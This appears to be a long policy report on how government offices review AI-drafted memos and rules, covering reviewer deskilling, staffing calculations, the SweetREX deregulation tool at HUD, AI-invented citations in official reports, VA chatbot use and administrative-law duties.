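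People may also remember little of the work they produce with AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 students who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of 26 who had worked without it. An analyst who drafts a memo with AI may similarly be unable to tell a supervisor where a number came from.

The most serious risk may be to people who haven't yet become experts. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, describes junior bank staff moving from writing first drafts to checking facts and reconciling numbers. Those checks may not teach them to notice what is missing. Sisodia also cites payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. An office that hires fewer juniors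 now will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, even if its current staff keep their skills.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

An office also has to decide how much to spend on maintaining skill, and Gan and Gan model that decision for an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside its reviewers. The chance of detecting a given error is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

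*K* is the reviewers' trained skill, and *G* is the information the checker adds, which is zero when the checker isn't working. The 0.25 stands for what untrained people can see, and 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

Because of the shape of this curve, skill is worth less when the checker is good. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), raising *K* from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from about 53 to 87 percent. With a strong one (*G* = 16), the same improvement increases it from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. Skill costs money to maintain, since analysts who practise unaided work produce less. An organisation with the strong checker therefore gets almost nothing for that money on an ordinary day, and in Gan and Gan's simulation it stops routine practice altogether:

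| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | All | None |
| Reviewers' skill (*K*) | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The organisation in the simulation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from every missed error. It still does better on average with the strong checker, missing 8.8 percent of errors over a long history, compared with 15.0 percent with the weak one. An organisation that bears only part of the harm, as a government office often does, would keep even less skill.

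These results are simulated from chosen parameters, so the 21.5 percent is not a forecast for any real office. The model also assumes that a better checker makes skill less useful while the checker is working, though Gan and Gan acknowledge that the opposite can happen. For instance, a tool that lists the studies a memo left out is more useful to the brake engineer, who can tell which ones matter, than to the generalist. An office with tools like that would have more reason to keep its specialists.

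An outage may do little harm in a policy office, because most memos can wait a day. When a memo can't wait, reviewers can hold back more of the drafts they doubt. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. A checker that keeps running but no longer fits the work is more dangerous than an outage, as when Congress has amended a statute and the checker still compares drafts with the old text. Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker on new cases from current work so that staff notice such a failure.

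### How much skill to hold in reserve

An office might plan to retrain its reviewers if the checker fails, but the drafts that arrive before the training takes effect still need review. Suppose that a share *q* of skill survives each period and that new training starts to count after *L* periods. To stay at or above the required level until then, the office must start with

required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1)

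If an office loses 10 percent of its skill per period and new training takes four periods to help, the office needs to start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372, times the required skill. Its skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000 times the requirement before the training helps. An office that started with exactly the required skill would fall to 0.729 times the requirement in the same time.

The reserve an office needs depends heavily on how long training takes. If training takes eight periods, the office would have to start with 2.09 times the requirement. If a period is three months, that is two years, which doesn't seem long for learning the history of a regulated industry. The calculation counts retirements and resignations as lost skill, so staff cuts raise the reserve an office needs while reducing the one it has. Experienced hires and training already under way lower the reserve needed.

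The 10 percent loss is hypothetical, and an office would have to measure its own. Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers without the checker on cases with known or planted errors, then repeating the test with new cases after some months. Even a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases would be too small to detect one period's loss in their example, so an office would need to combine results from several reviewers or wait longer between tests.

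### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators already require people who supervise automated systems to keep practising. A US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, according to Gan and Gan. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

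Both rules require recent practice, however long a person's past experience. Some evidence supports this approach. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots handled a manual landing approach than total flying experience was.

Encouraging practice is less useful if no one records whether it happens. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

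### A quota of memos written without AI

An equivalent rule for policy offices could require every reviewer to write one memo a quarter without AI, in the subject they review. If each memo takes 20 hours, six reviewers would spend 120 hours a quarter on this. In the earlier example, each reviewer had 20 hours a week for review, or 1,560 hours a quarter for all six, so the memos would take up about 8 percent of their review time. The net loss of review time would be smaller, because the office would otherwise have spent some of those hours reviewing AI drafts of the same memos.

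The office should assign memos on questions that require analysts to go back to the raw reports and talk to inspectors. An analyst who writes four routine briefings a year will meet the quota without learning where the accident data are unreliable. A colleague who knows the subject should comment on each memo, since practice without feedback can reinforce mistakes.

A quota is easy to count but doesn't show whether reviewers can still find errors. The reactor rules therefore also require a yearly test. An office could do the same by having reviewers check, without AI, a memo containing planted errors. Anyone who did badly would review alongside a colleague for a while. Work produced with AI can't replace the test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that someone who learns from AI and someone who lets it do the work can produce the same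 output.

Medicine is moving in this direction. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to track doctors' performance with and without it. But the colonoscopy researcher Yuichi Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". An office that adopts a quota should therefore treat it as an experiment and check whether test scores fall.

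New analysts would need to draft more than one memo a quarter by hand. Riva and colleagues propose that people still building a skill make their own attempt before seeing the AI's. For a new analyst in the safety office, that could mean drafting most memos by hand in the first year and then comparing each with the model's version. The brake engineer would have to comment on those drafts, which would leave fewer hours for reviewing the AI's.

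## Deadlines, authority and legal duties in government review

Even an expert reviewer can't fix a bad draft if time runs out or their objections have no effect. Both problems appear in documents about SweetREX, the AI tool that DOGE brought to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. SweetREX compared each section of HUD's regulations with the statute behind it and recommended keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. Staff then reviewed the recommendations. The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained DOGE's slides and its instructions to reviewers through freedom-of-information requests.

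### Minutes per regulation, milliseconds per comment

DOGE claimed in its slides that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on a Washington Post report. Ten working days contain 80 hours, so one person checking every recommendation would have had about 4.4 minutes for each, and five people sharing the work would have had 22. Twenty-two minutes may be enough to check a section that repeats the statute, but not one that took the department years to negotiate.

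HUD staff confirmed less than DOGE claimed. Three employees told the Post that the tool had reviewed hundreds, perhaps more than 1,000, lines of regulation. A section can run to many lines, so the real workload may have been much smaller. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes a passage in which one employee said the tool had misread the law in a couple of places and marked valid language as going beyond the statute. So at least one person had the time and knowledge to catch some of the tool's mistakes. It is unclear whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, and FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* notes that the department's inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

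DOGE's plan for public comments was faster still. One of the slides released with the reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), puts the time lawyers need to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments at ten hours, or 0.2 hours with AI. The AI figure is 720 seconds, or about 0.007 seconds per comment. The software would sort the comments into groups of similar arguments, and staff would choose which arguments to address in the final rule rather than read every comment. If the software produced 40 groups, staff would have 18 seconds for each.

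The ten-hour figure is just as odd, since it allows people working without AI 0.36 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly. So large an error about ordinary work is a reason to doubt the estimate for AI-assisted work too. The documents describe plans, and nothing in them shows that HUD handled any comments this way.

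The best example of a sign-off speed confirmed under oath is older and involves no AI. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which is about one a minute over 168 working hours. In many of them he swore to personal knowledge of debts he had not checked. Courts had accepted such affidavits for years before GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in 2010. In 2012, GMAC and four other mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with federal and state authorities.

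### What it costs to object

DOGE told HUD's reviewers to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case". The amount they had to write depended on which way they disagreed:

| Reviewer's choice | Explanation required |
|---|---|
| Accept a deletion | None |
| Delete a section the tool would keep | About one sentence |
| Keep a section the tool would delete | Three or four sentences |

The longer explanation would ideally cover why the section was essential to the department's mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of a program. DOGE staff would then go over the suggested changes with the reviewer, sometimes with a lawyer present. Reviewers could flag a section for rewriting only "as a last resort". If a reviewer disagreed with 300 of the 1,083 recommendations and spent ten minutes explaining each disagreement, the explanations alone would take 50 of the 80 hours.

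A small calculation shows how this could affect what reviewers let through. Suppose that objecting costs a reviewer *C*, that an error they let through costs them *B* if someone traces it back to them, and that this happens with probability *d*. A reviewer who considers only their own interest will object when the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds

*C* / (*dB*)

If *B* is the equivalent of 40 hours' work and *d* is one in 20, a reviewer who needs ten minutes to explain an objection benefits from objecting only when the recommendation has more than an 8.3 percent chance of being wrong. If the explanation takes three minutes, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent. If nobody records who approved what, *d* is zero and the reviewer has no selfish reason to object. Many officials object out of duty, but a process that depends on this will lose some objections when people are tired or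 worried about their jobs.

Formally, HUD's reviewers could keep any section, exclude one from the process, or mark a disagreement between reviewers as unresolved. DOGE promised in its slides that agency teams would "make all the decisions". Asking reviewers for written reasons is reasonable, because a reviewer who overrules a sound draft on a hunch makes it worse. But DOGE mainly asked for reasons to keep rules, and an agency also needs good reasons to drop one. The Supreme Court applied that requirement in *State Farm*, to a rule the government had rescinded.

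### Documents that went out with errors

Official documents had cited nonexistent sources before the teen pregnancy grant notices did. In May 2025, a commission of cabinet members and other senior officials, chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 sources did not appear to exist. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes the use of AI in the report as a matter of widespread speculation. The Washington Post found firmer evidence in the footnotes, where some web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations.

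The commission was responsible for the report, but it didn't say who was supposed to check the footnotes. The White House called the errors formatting issues, and the department corrected them. That spring the department was also cutting about a quarter of its workforce. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that anyone who left would have checked the report.

In Australia, the employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written. He then found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded the final instalment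 of its fee.

Deloitte's reviewers and the officials who accepted the report could both have caught those errors. Deloitte is one of the world's largest professional services firms, so a shortage of government analysts can't be the whole explanation. A better-staffed department might have noticed the problem with the book, but only if someone there had looked up the references or knew the field as well as Rudge did.

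South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 after journalists found that some of its academic references were fictitious. The cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. That explanation doesn't establish whether the department's staff lacked the time to check the references or had the time and didn't check them.

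Unlike in the other cases, nobody has identified a particular wrong document at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) found that staff were using two general-purpose chatbots for clinical work. Of 135 prompts that staff shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for drafting clinical notes. VA required testing, monitoring and extra human oversight for a specialised tool that drafts such notes, but not for the chatbots. Its leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and left users to check the output.

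The inspector general attributes this to a policy choice and does not mention a lack of staff. VA leaders had prioritized quick access over safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), VA aims to have new guidance and safeguards by April 2027, but the health official who signed that plan has since resigned, and the department's chief AI officer announced his departure before the review came out.

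VA OIG also cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found false statements at a rate of 1.5 percent, 44 percent of them serious, and omissions at a rate of 3.5 percent, 17 percent of them serious. The rate was therefore about 0.7 percent for serious false statements and 0.6 percent for serious omissions. A clinician who rereads the note may spot a false statement, but will find an omission only by remembering the visit or checking the transcript.

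The inspectors themselves used one of the chatbots to go through interview transcripts and documents. They disclosed this and say they checked the output against the source material before editing the report. They had conducted the interviews and still had the transcripts, so they were better placed to check the output than most reviewers of a finished memo are.

None of this gives a failure rate. An error becomes public only if somebody outside looks for it. Journalists, an academic and an opposing lawyer found the errors in the grant notices and the three reports above. Four known cases could mean four flawed documents if outsiders catch every one, or 400 if they catch one in 100. Outsiders also mostly catch invented sources, and rarely a bad assumption in a cost model.

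A lack of error reports inside an agency is also poor evidence that AI errors are rare. The inspector general searched VA's patient-safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. But the system had no category for AI-related errors, and VA can't tell which records a chatbot helped to write. To measure the error rate, an agency would have to thoroughly check a random sample of documents, including ones nobody has complained about.

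### What US administrative law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules, requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". It sets no minimum number of hours for review, but courts have worked out over the decades what an agency must do to avoid such a finding. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis apply those rulings to an agency that lets a model write a rule and gives the result only a cursory look.

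An agency must examine the relevant data, consider the relevant factors and give its actual reasons. Ascher and Lewis argue that officials who rubber-stamp a model's choice have not done this, even if the text contains plausible reasons. A court could find the reasons "contrived", meaning the agency invented them to support a decision it had already made.

The agency must also consider significant public comments. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to regulations, has warned that an agency may breach this duty if its decision-maker relies on "severely skewed staff summaries". An AI's grouping of 100,000 comments would serve the same purpose as a staff summary, so the warning plausibly applies to it. Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that the rule's limits are far from clear.

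A reviewer with 12 minutes could not tell whether the summary was skewed. If the AI had dropped an argument that appears in 1 percent of the comments, a reviewer who read 12 comments at random, at a minute each, would have an 11 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99^12). Reading 300 would raise the chance to 95 percent and take five hours. Neither sample would be likely to include an argument made only once, though a single letter, such as one from an engineer, may be enough to undo a rule.

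Courts already require agencies that rely on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its method. Ascher and Lewis think an agency using a language model must similarly explain how it chose the model, prompted it and validated its outputs. That is hard when the agency bought the system from a vendor. SweetREX ran mainly on Google's Gemini, and agencies buy most AI under commercial-product rules that give them little power to demand details about its training. The Center for Progressive Reform wants agencies to negotiate for those details, which would slow purchasing. But the prompts and tests are the agency's own, so an office that keeps both could answer much of what a court might ask without the vendor's help, although the Transportation Department's seven-day deletion rule makes such records harder to keep.

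A court can also disqualify an official for prejudging a matter if the official has an "unalterably closed mind", although Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met that standard. They suggest that a model prompted to defend one outcome might come closer to meeting it, because the model may be unable to report that a critic has a point. An agency could reply that its officials, not the model, made the decision.

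Courts may miss inadequate review because they are reluctant to probe what officials were thinking and look instead at the agency's process and written record. A fluent preamble can look well reasoned even if no one did the reasoning, and a court may never learn that the reviewer had only four minutes for the review. Former federal officials quoted by SEJ warn that courts may overturn actions that agencies took with AI, but this is most likely when the errors are visible in the text. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They note that pure rubber-stamping may be unrealistic and that DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI.

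### The ruling on the grant notices

*Hennepin County v. HHS*, the case about the teen pregnancy grants, is the 2026 ruling that comes closest to testing these duties. On August 19, Judge Cooper found the new policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" and blocked it while the case continues. The judge did not rule on whether an agency may draft with AI, and HHS would have had the same problem if a person had invented the footnotes. As Crosscheck quotes the opinion, HHS was entitled to its own views on preventing teen pregnancy, but could not impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that were "unreasonable or unexplained".

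The court acted quickly, 36 days after the plaintiffs sued, but too late to prevent some of the harm. HHS had cancelled most of the existing grants within 72 hours of issuing the new criteria, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, a statement from Public Citizen, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. Common Dreams reports that the judge did not restore about $67 million in terminated grants because it was unclear whether he had the authority to do so. Filings listed by Georgetown Law show that the two sides were still arguing in mid-September over whether to hold the funds.

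### High-impact and high-risk AI

The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Agencies must then test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum also tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation, and that instruction guided VA's leaders.

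The safeguards depend on a label that the agency itself applies. VA gave it to the specialised note-taking tool but not to the chatbots, although most of the clinical prompts that staff shared were for similar work. An agency that drafts rules with AI could likewise argue that its officials' judgment was the principal basis for the rule and the AI draft was only a starting point. The less those officials review the draft, the weaker that argument is, but outsiders may have no way to test it.

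Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", to support them, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where the organisation controls them. These duties cover most of what a meaningful review needs, though neither article sets a minimum time for review.

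The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they won't cover most policy drafting. The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as deciding who gets public benefits or asylum, so using a chatbot to draft a ministry memo on brake inspections will usually fall outside it.

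### Whether a named reviewer makes a difference

Some critics think rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency answers the public's objections by promising a human check, then adopts a tool it could not otherwise have defended. When the tool fails, the blame falls on a front-line employee who had little chance of catching the error.

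VA's approach fits this description fairly well. Its leaders emphasised the user's responsibility, and its plan for new guidance includes penalties for inappropriate use. But the plan also includes testing, monitoring and training, which would move some of the responsibility back to the department.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm for the decision and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. For AI-drafted analysis, the agency could produce that evidence by testing whether reviewers catch planted errors. An agency whose reviewers caught only one serious error in five could not then cite their review as a safeguard.

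The reply to Green is that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. But in an earlier study of professional pilots, led by Mosier, telling pilots they were accountable made no difference, although those who already felt responsible for their performance double-checked the automation more often.

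Jeffrey Stephan was also a named signatory and swore to each affidavit, yet he signed one a minute. The participants in the flight simulator could respond to accountability by checking their instruments, but Stephan's job was to sign documents, and he could have responded only by signing far fewer. Naming the reviewer therefore probably helps when that person has the time to look and the power to refuse. Without those, it mainly determines in advance who will be blamed for mistakes.

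In the tank-car example, the office could let the brake engineer hold the draft by writing one sentence about what looks wrong with the cost estimate. The package would wait until someone fixed the estimate or overruled the engineer in writing, under their own name. The administrator could still send the rule to OIRA on day 30, but would be responsible if the estimate turned out to be wrong. A stubborn engineer could delay the rule this way, so the office would need a time limit for settling each objection. It would also have to keep the record for longer than seven days.

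## Calculating how many reviewers an office needs

None of the rules described so far sets a ratio of reviewers to AI-drafted documents. An agency could comply with the Transportation Department's order or the EU's AI Act with one qualified person or fifty. The research described so far doesn't give a ratio either, so an office has to calculate its own.

A single ratio would not be much use anyway. OIRA, the White House office that reviews major rules, had 57 to 61 staff in the early 1990s and expected to have 58 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). Yet from 1991 to 1993 it handled considerably more rules and took less time over each, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 6* notes. This is probably partly because agencies also had to send OIRA routine rules until September 1993, when an executive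 order limited review to "significant" ones.

The same number of reviewers per document can therefore mean either a careful check or a glance. The number an office needs depends on how much harm an error would do, how often the drafts contain errors, and how quickly its reviewers find them.

### From error rates to hours to people

The calculation uses the escape-rate formula from the section on workload. In that formula, *p*₀ is the share of drafts with a serious error before review, *p*∞ is the share that would still have one however long the review lasted, and *κ* is verification skill. The office also has to choose *p*∗, the escape rate it will tolerate. Setting the formula equal to *p*∗ and solving for the hours per memo gives

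*r* = (1 / *κ*) × ln((*p*₀ − *p*∞) / (*p*∗ − *p*∞))

If *M* memos arrive each week, and each reviewer has *h* hours a week for review and books a share *u* of them, the office needs

*N* = *M* × *r* / (*h* × *u*)

reviewers.

The invented office described earlier has errors in 30 percent of drafts, a *p*∞ of 3 percent and a *κ* of 0.3 per hour. If it will tolerate errors in 5 percent of the memos it releases, each memo needs ln(0.27 / 0.02) / 0.3, or 8.7 hours of review. The office produces 60 memos a week, and its reviewers each have 20 hours a week for review and book 80 percent of them, or 16 hours. It therefore needs 60 × 8.7 / 16, which rounds up to 33 reviewers, but it has six.

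The office books only 80 percent of the hours because drafts wait much longer when it has less slack, as in the earlier queueing example.

The table shows how the answer changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Hours per memo | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 33 |
| Reviewers twice as skilled (*κ* = 0.6) | 4.3 | 17 |
| Errors in 10% of drafts | 4.2 | 16 |
| Tolerate errors in 10% of released memos | 4.5 | 17 |
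| Tolerate errors in 4% of released memos | 11.0 | 42 |
| 20 memos a week | 8.7 | 11 |
| Book all 20 hours | 8.7 | 27 |

None of these changes reduces the number of reviewers needed to six. Six reviewers would have 1.6 hours for each of the 60 memos. To reach a 5 percent escape rate in that time, they would need either a *κ* of 1.6, more than five times the original, or a model that made serious errors in only about 6 percent of its drafts.

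A better model, which may seem the easier of these to obtain, might not reduce the number of reviewers needed, because its remaining errors may be harder to find. If the share of flawed drafts fell from 30 to 10 percent but *κ* fell by half because the remaining errors were subtler, each memo would still need 8.4 hours and the office would still need 32 reviewers.

Extra staff can't make up for missing knowledge either, because the formula has no solution when *p*∗ is at or below *p*∞. If generalists have a *p*∞ of 4.5 percent, each memo takes 13.1 hours and the office needs 50 generalists, but if their *p*∞ is 5 percent, no number of generalists is enough.

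The formula also gives the number of reviewers who need to be at work, so the office has to employ more to cover time off. If reviewers work 45 weeks a year, it has to employ 38. Having each reviewer write one memo a quarter without AI, to keep up their skill, adds about three more.

### How long real reviewers take

The inputs above are invented, so it helps to compare the 8.7 hours with how long reviewers take elsewhere. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed people whom scientific journals had asked to review a manuscript in 2020. The paper's results table lists a median time of four hours for a first review and two hours for a revised version.

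The Unjournal organises evaluations of research, mostly in economics and policy, and its evaluators take longer. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of eight hours and a range of 3 to 32. The evaluators had a median of ten years in their field, so they are more like the brake engineer than the generalist. Both sets of times are self-reported.

In the example office, spending four hours on each memo would require 15 reviewers and leave errors in 11 percent of memos. Spending eight hours would require 30 and leave errors in 5.4 percent. An expert could plausibly spend 8.7 hours on a substantial analysis. But peer reviewers mainly judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions, and seldom check every figure against its source. An office that wants its reviewers to judge methods and check figures may need to give them longer.

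OIRA is a closer comparison for rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counts 449 rules that the White House reviewed in 2025, down from 554 in 2024. Of the 449, 98 were economically significant. If all 58 OIRA staff had done nothing but review rules, they could have spent about 270 staff hours on each one (58 × 2,080 / 449, counting leave as working time).

The real figure is much lower, because OIRA also approves government forms and sets policy on statistics, privacy and information. The Congressional Research Service looked up OIRA in a commercial staff directory in January 2025. Of the 62 people listed, about 21 were in the three branches that cover subjects such as the environment, health and transport. If those 21 did all the rule reviews, they would have had about 97 hours for each rule. This estimate is rough because it is unclear how OIRA divides the reviews among its branches,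 and the directory listed a third of the staff under no branch or under the administrator's office. The transportation and security branch, which would presumably get the tank-car rule, had about four people.

Even 97 hours is 11 times the formula's figure for a memo, and OIRA spends that time on a draft the agency's own economists and lawyers have already checked. An agency that uses AI to write rules therefore can't base its staffing on the time it takes to review a memo.

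OIRA may soon have less time for each rule. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 memorandum that cut the maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, or to 14 for repeals of rules deemed "facially unlawful". Earlier that year, the president also ordered independent agencies to start sending their rules to OIRA. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists 111 pending actions on January 5, 2026. If all of them had faced a 28-day limit from that day, 21 people working on nothing else would have had about 30 staff hours for each.

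### Counting the scarce role

An office can hire many reviewers and still have too few people to settle their disagreements. This happened at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers assess each paper and area chairs reconcile the assessments and help decide which papers to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60 percent, and the list of reviewers more than doubled after the conference introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement. The requirement did not cover area chairs, and their number grew by only 32 percent. Gan and Gan calculate that submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1, even though submissions per listed reviewer fell. At NeurIPS, another large conference in the field, submissions per area chair rose from 11.2 to 13.0.

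The example office could make the same mistake by hiring 27 junior reviewers to reach 33. If they raised two objections per memo, someone with enough knowledge and authority would have to settle 120 objections a week. At 20 minutes each, this would take 40 hours, which is the bookable time of two and a half senior people. An office should therefore do a separate calculation for each kind of work that only a few of its staff can do, such as legal review or settling disputes about the cost model.

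### Sorting memos by stakes

An office can save the most time by reviewing some memos less thoroughly than others. Suppose an error in 15 of the 60 memos could do serious harm. If the office spends the full 8.7 hours on each of those 15 and one hour on each of the other 45, it needs about 175 hours of review a week, or 11 reviewers instead of 33.

The escape rate for the 45 memos rises from 5 to 23 percent. Across all 60, the office would release about 11 flawed memos a week, compared with three if it fully reviewed every one. Sorting therefore saves 345 hours a week and lets through about eight more flawed memos, which is 43 hours saved for each one. It is worth doing if the average error in a low-stakes memo does less damage than the loss of 43 hours of a reviewer's time. A wrong date in the briefing for a routine meeting does far less damage than that, while a misread statute in a letter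 that 200 companies will rely on does more.

Bartolucci and Vivo's rule for how long to check a draft gives almost the same split. Under their rule, if two drafts are equally risky but an error in one would do ten times as much harm, the reviewer should spend ln(10) / 0.3, or 7.7 hours, longer on that one. An office that spends 8.7 hours on important memos and one hour on others is therefore treating errors in the important ones as ten times as harmful. If they were 100 times as harmful, the gap should be about 15 hours.

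Managers can usually judge a draft's stakes from its subject and audience before anyone reads it. They will sometimes be wrong, especially when someone later reuses the text. For example, a background paragraph from a low-stakes briefing may reappear a year later in the preamble of a rule. The office could therefore label lightly reviewed memos and require a full review before anyone copies from them.

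State food-benefit agencies also sort cases by the risk of an error. Chohlas-Wood describes a state that planned to double-check certain cases before payment and projected that three simple rules for choosing them would cut its payment error rate by about 25 percent. Experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes per case to check income alone, and about seven and a half to check other parts too. The state could choose its rules using historical data on where errors occurred. Most policy offices have no such record for memos, so they would have to start by sorting memos by their stakes and learn about risk as they go.

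If the office fully reviewed three of the 45 low-stakes memos each week, chosen at random, it would need two more reviewers. They would prevent only about one flawed memo every two weeks. The main benefit would be learning which subjects and kinds of claim the model gets wrong.

### A cap on drafts

Even with sorting, six reviewers are not enough, because the 15 full reviews alone take 130 hours a week and the reviewers have 96. They can fully review 11 memos a week. If the office wrote 20 memos a week, as it did before it adopted AI, and divided the review hours equally among them, the escape rate would be 9.4 percent. At 60 memos a week, it would be about 20 percent. Under Jordan Ascher's principle that an agency should use models only as fast as its people can check them, this office would write at most 11 memos a week.

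Under the cap, the office turns away some memos that would have been useful. The administrator may make a worse decision on brake inspections with no memo than with one that has a 20 percent chance of a serious error. A cap does the least harm when people make many of the requests only because drafts have become easy to produce.

The office could also set the cap in review hours instead of memos. Each division would get a set number of review hours each week, to use on one full review or several light ones. A manager who wanted yet another briefing on the same subject would then have to give up the review of something else. The cap should also cover memos that people write, because those need review too, and because a cap on AI drafts alone would give staff a reason to hide their use of AI.

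### Outlines before drafts

Before opening the AI's draft, the brake engineer in the earlier example wrote half a page on what the rule should compare. If this takes an hour, it adds no time overall when it raises *κ* from 0.3 to about 0.34, because the rest of the review then takes an hour less. It would also be worth the hour if it lowered *p*∞ from 3 to 2 percent by revealing omissions the engineer would otherwise never notice.

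An office could use little staff time to test whether outlines help. Writing outlines for all 15 high-stakes memos would take about one reviewer's time, and the test requires outlines for only half of them. Each week, the office could pick that half at random and have reviewers write the outlines. After a few months, it could compare the number of omissions reviewers found with and without an outline.

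### Whether a second reviewer helps

Managers often respond to a serious mistake by requiring a second signature. If two reviewers each independently catch 80 percent of errors, only 4 percent get through. But each may relax because the other will also be looking. If both then catch only 55 percent, about 20 percent get through, the same as with one careful reviewer.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automated aid failed to flag and to follow the aid when it was wrong. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, but didn't reduce how often they missed problems it failed to flag.

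Hospitals have used double checks for decades, often requiring two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it. In *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research and found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers prevent more errors than one.

*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021) suggests a reason. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at a children's hospital, where policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses they observed. Nurses checked only 36 of those independently. In 3,296 cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Among the doses that required a double check, errors were not significantly less common when nurses completed it.

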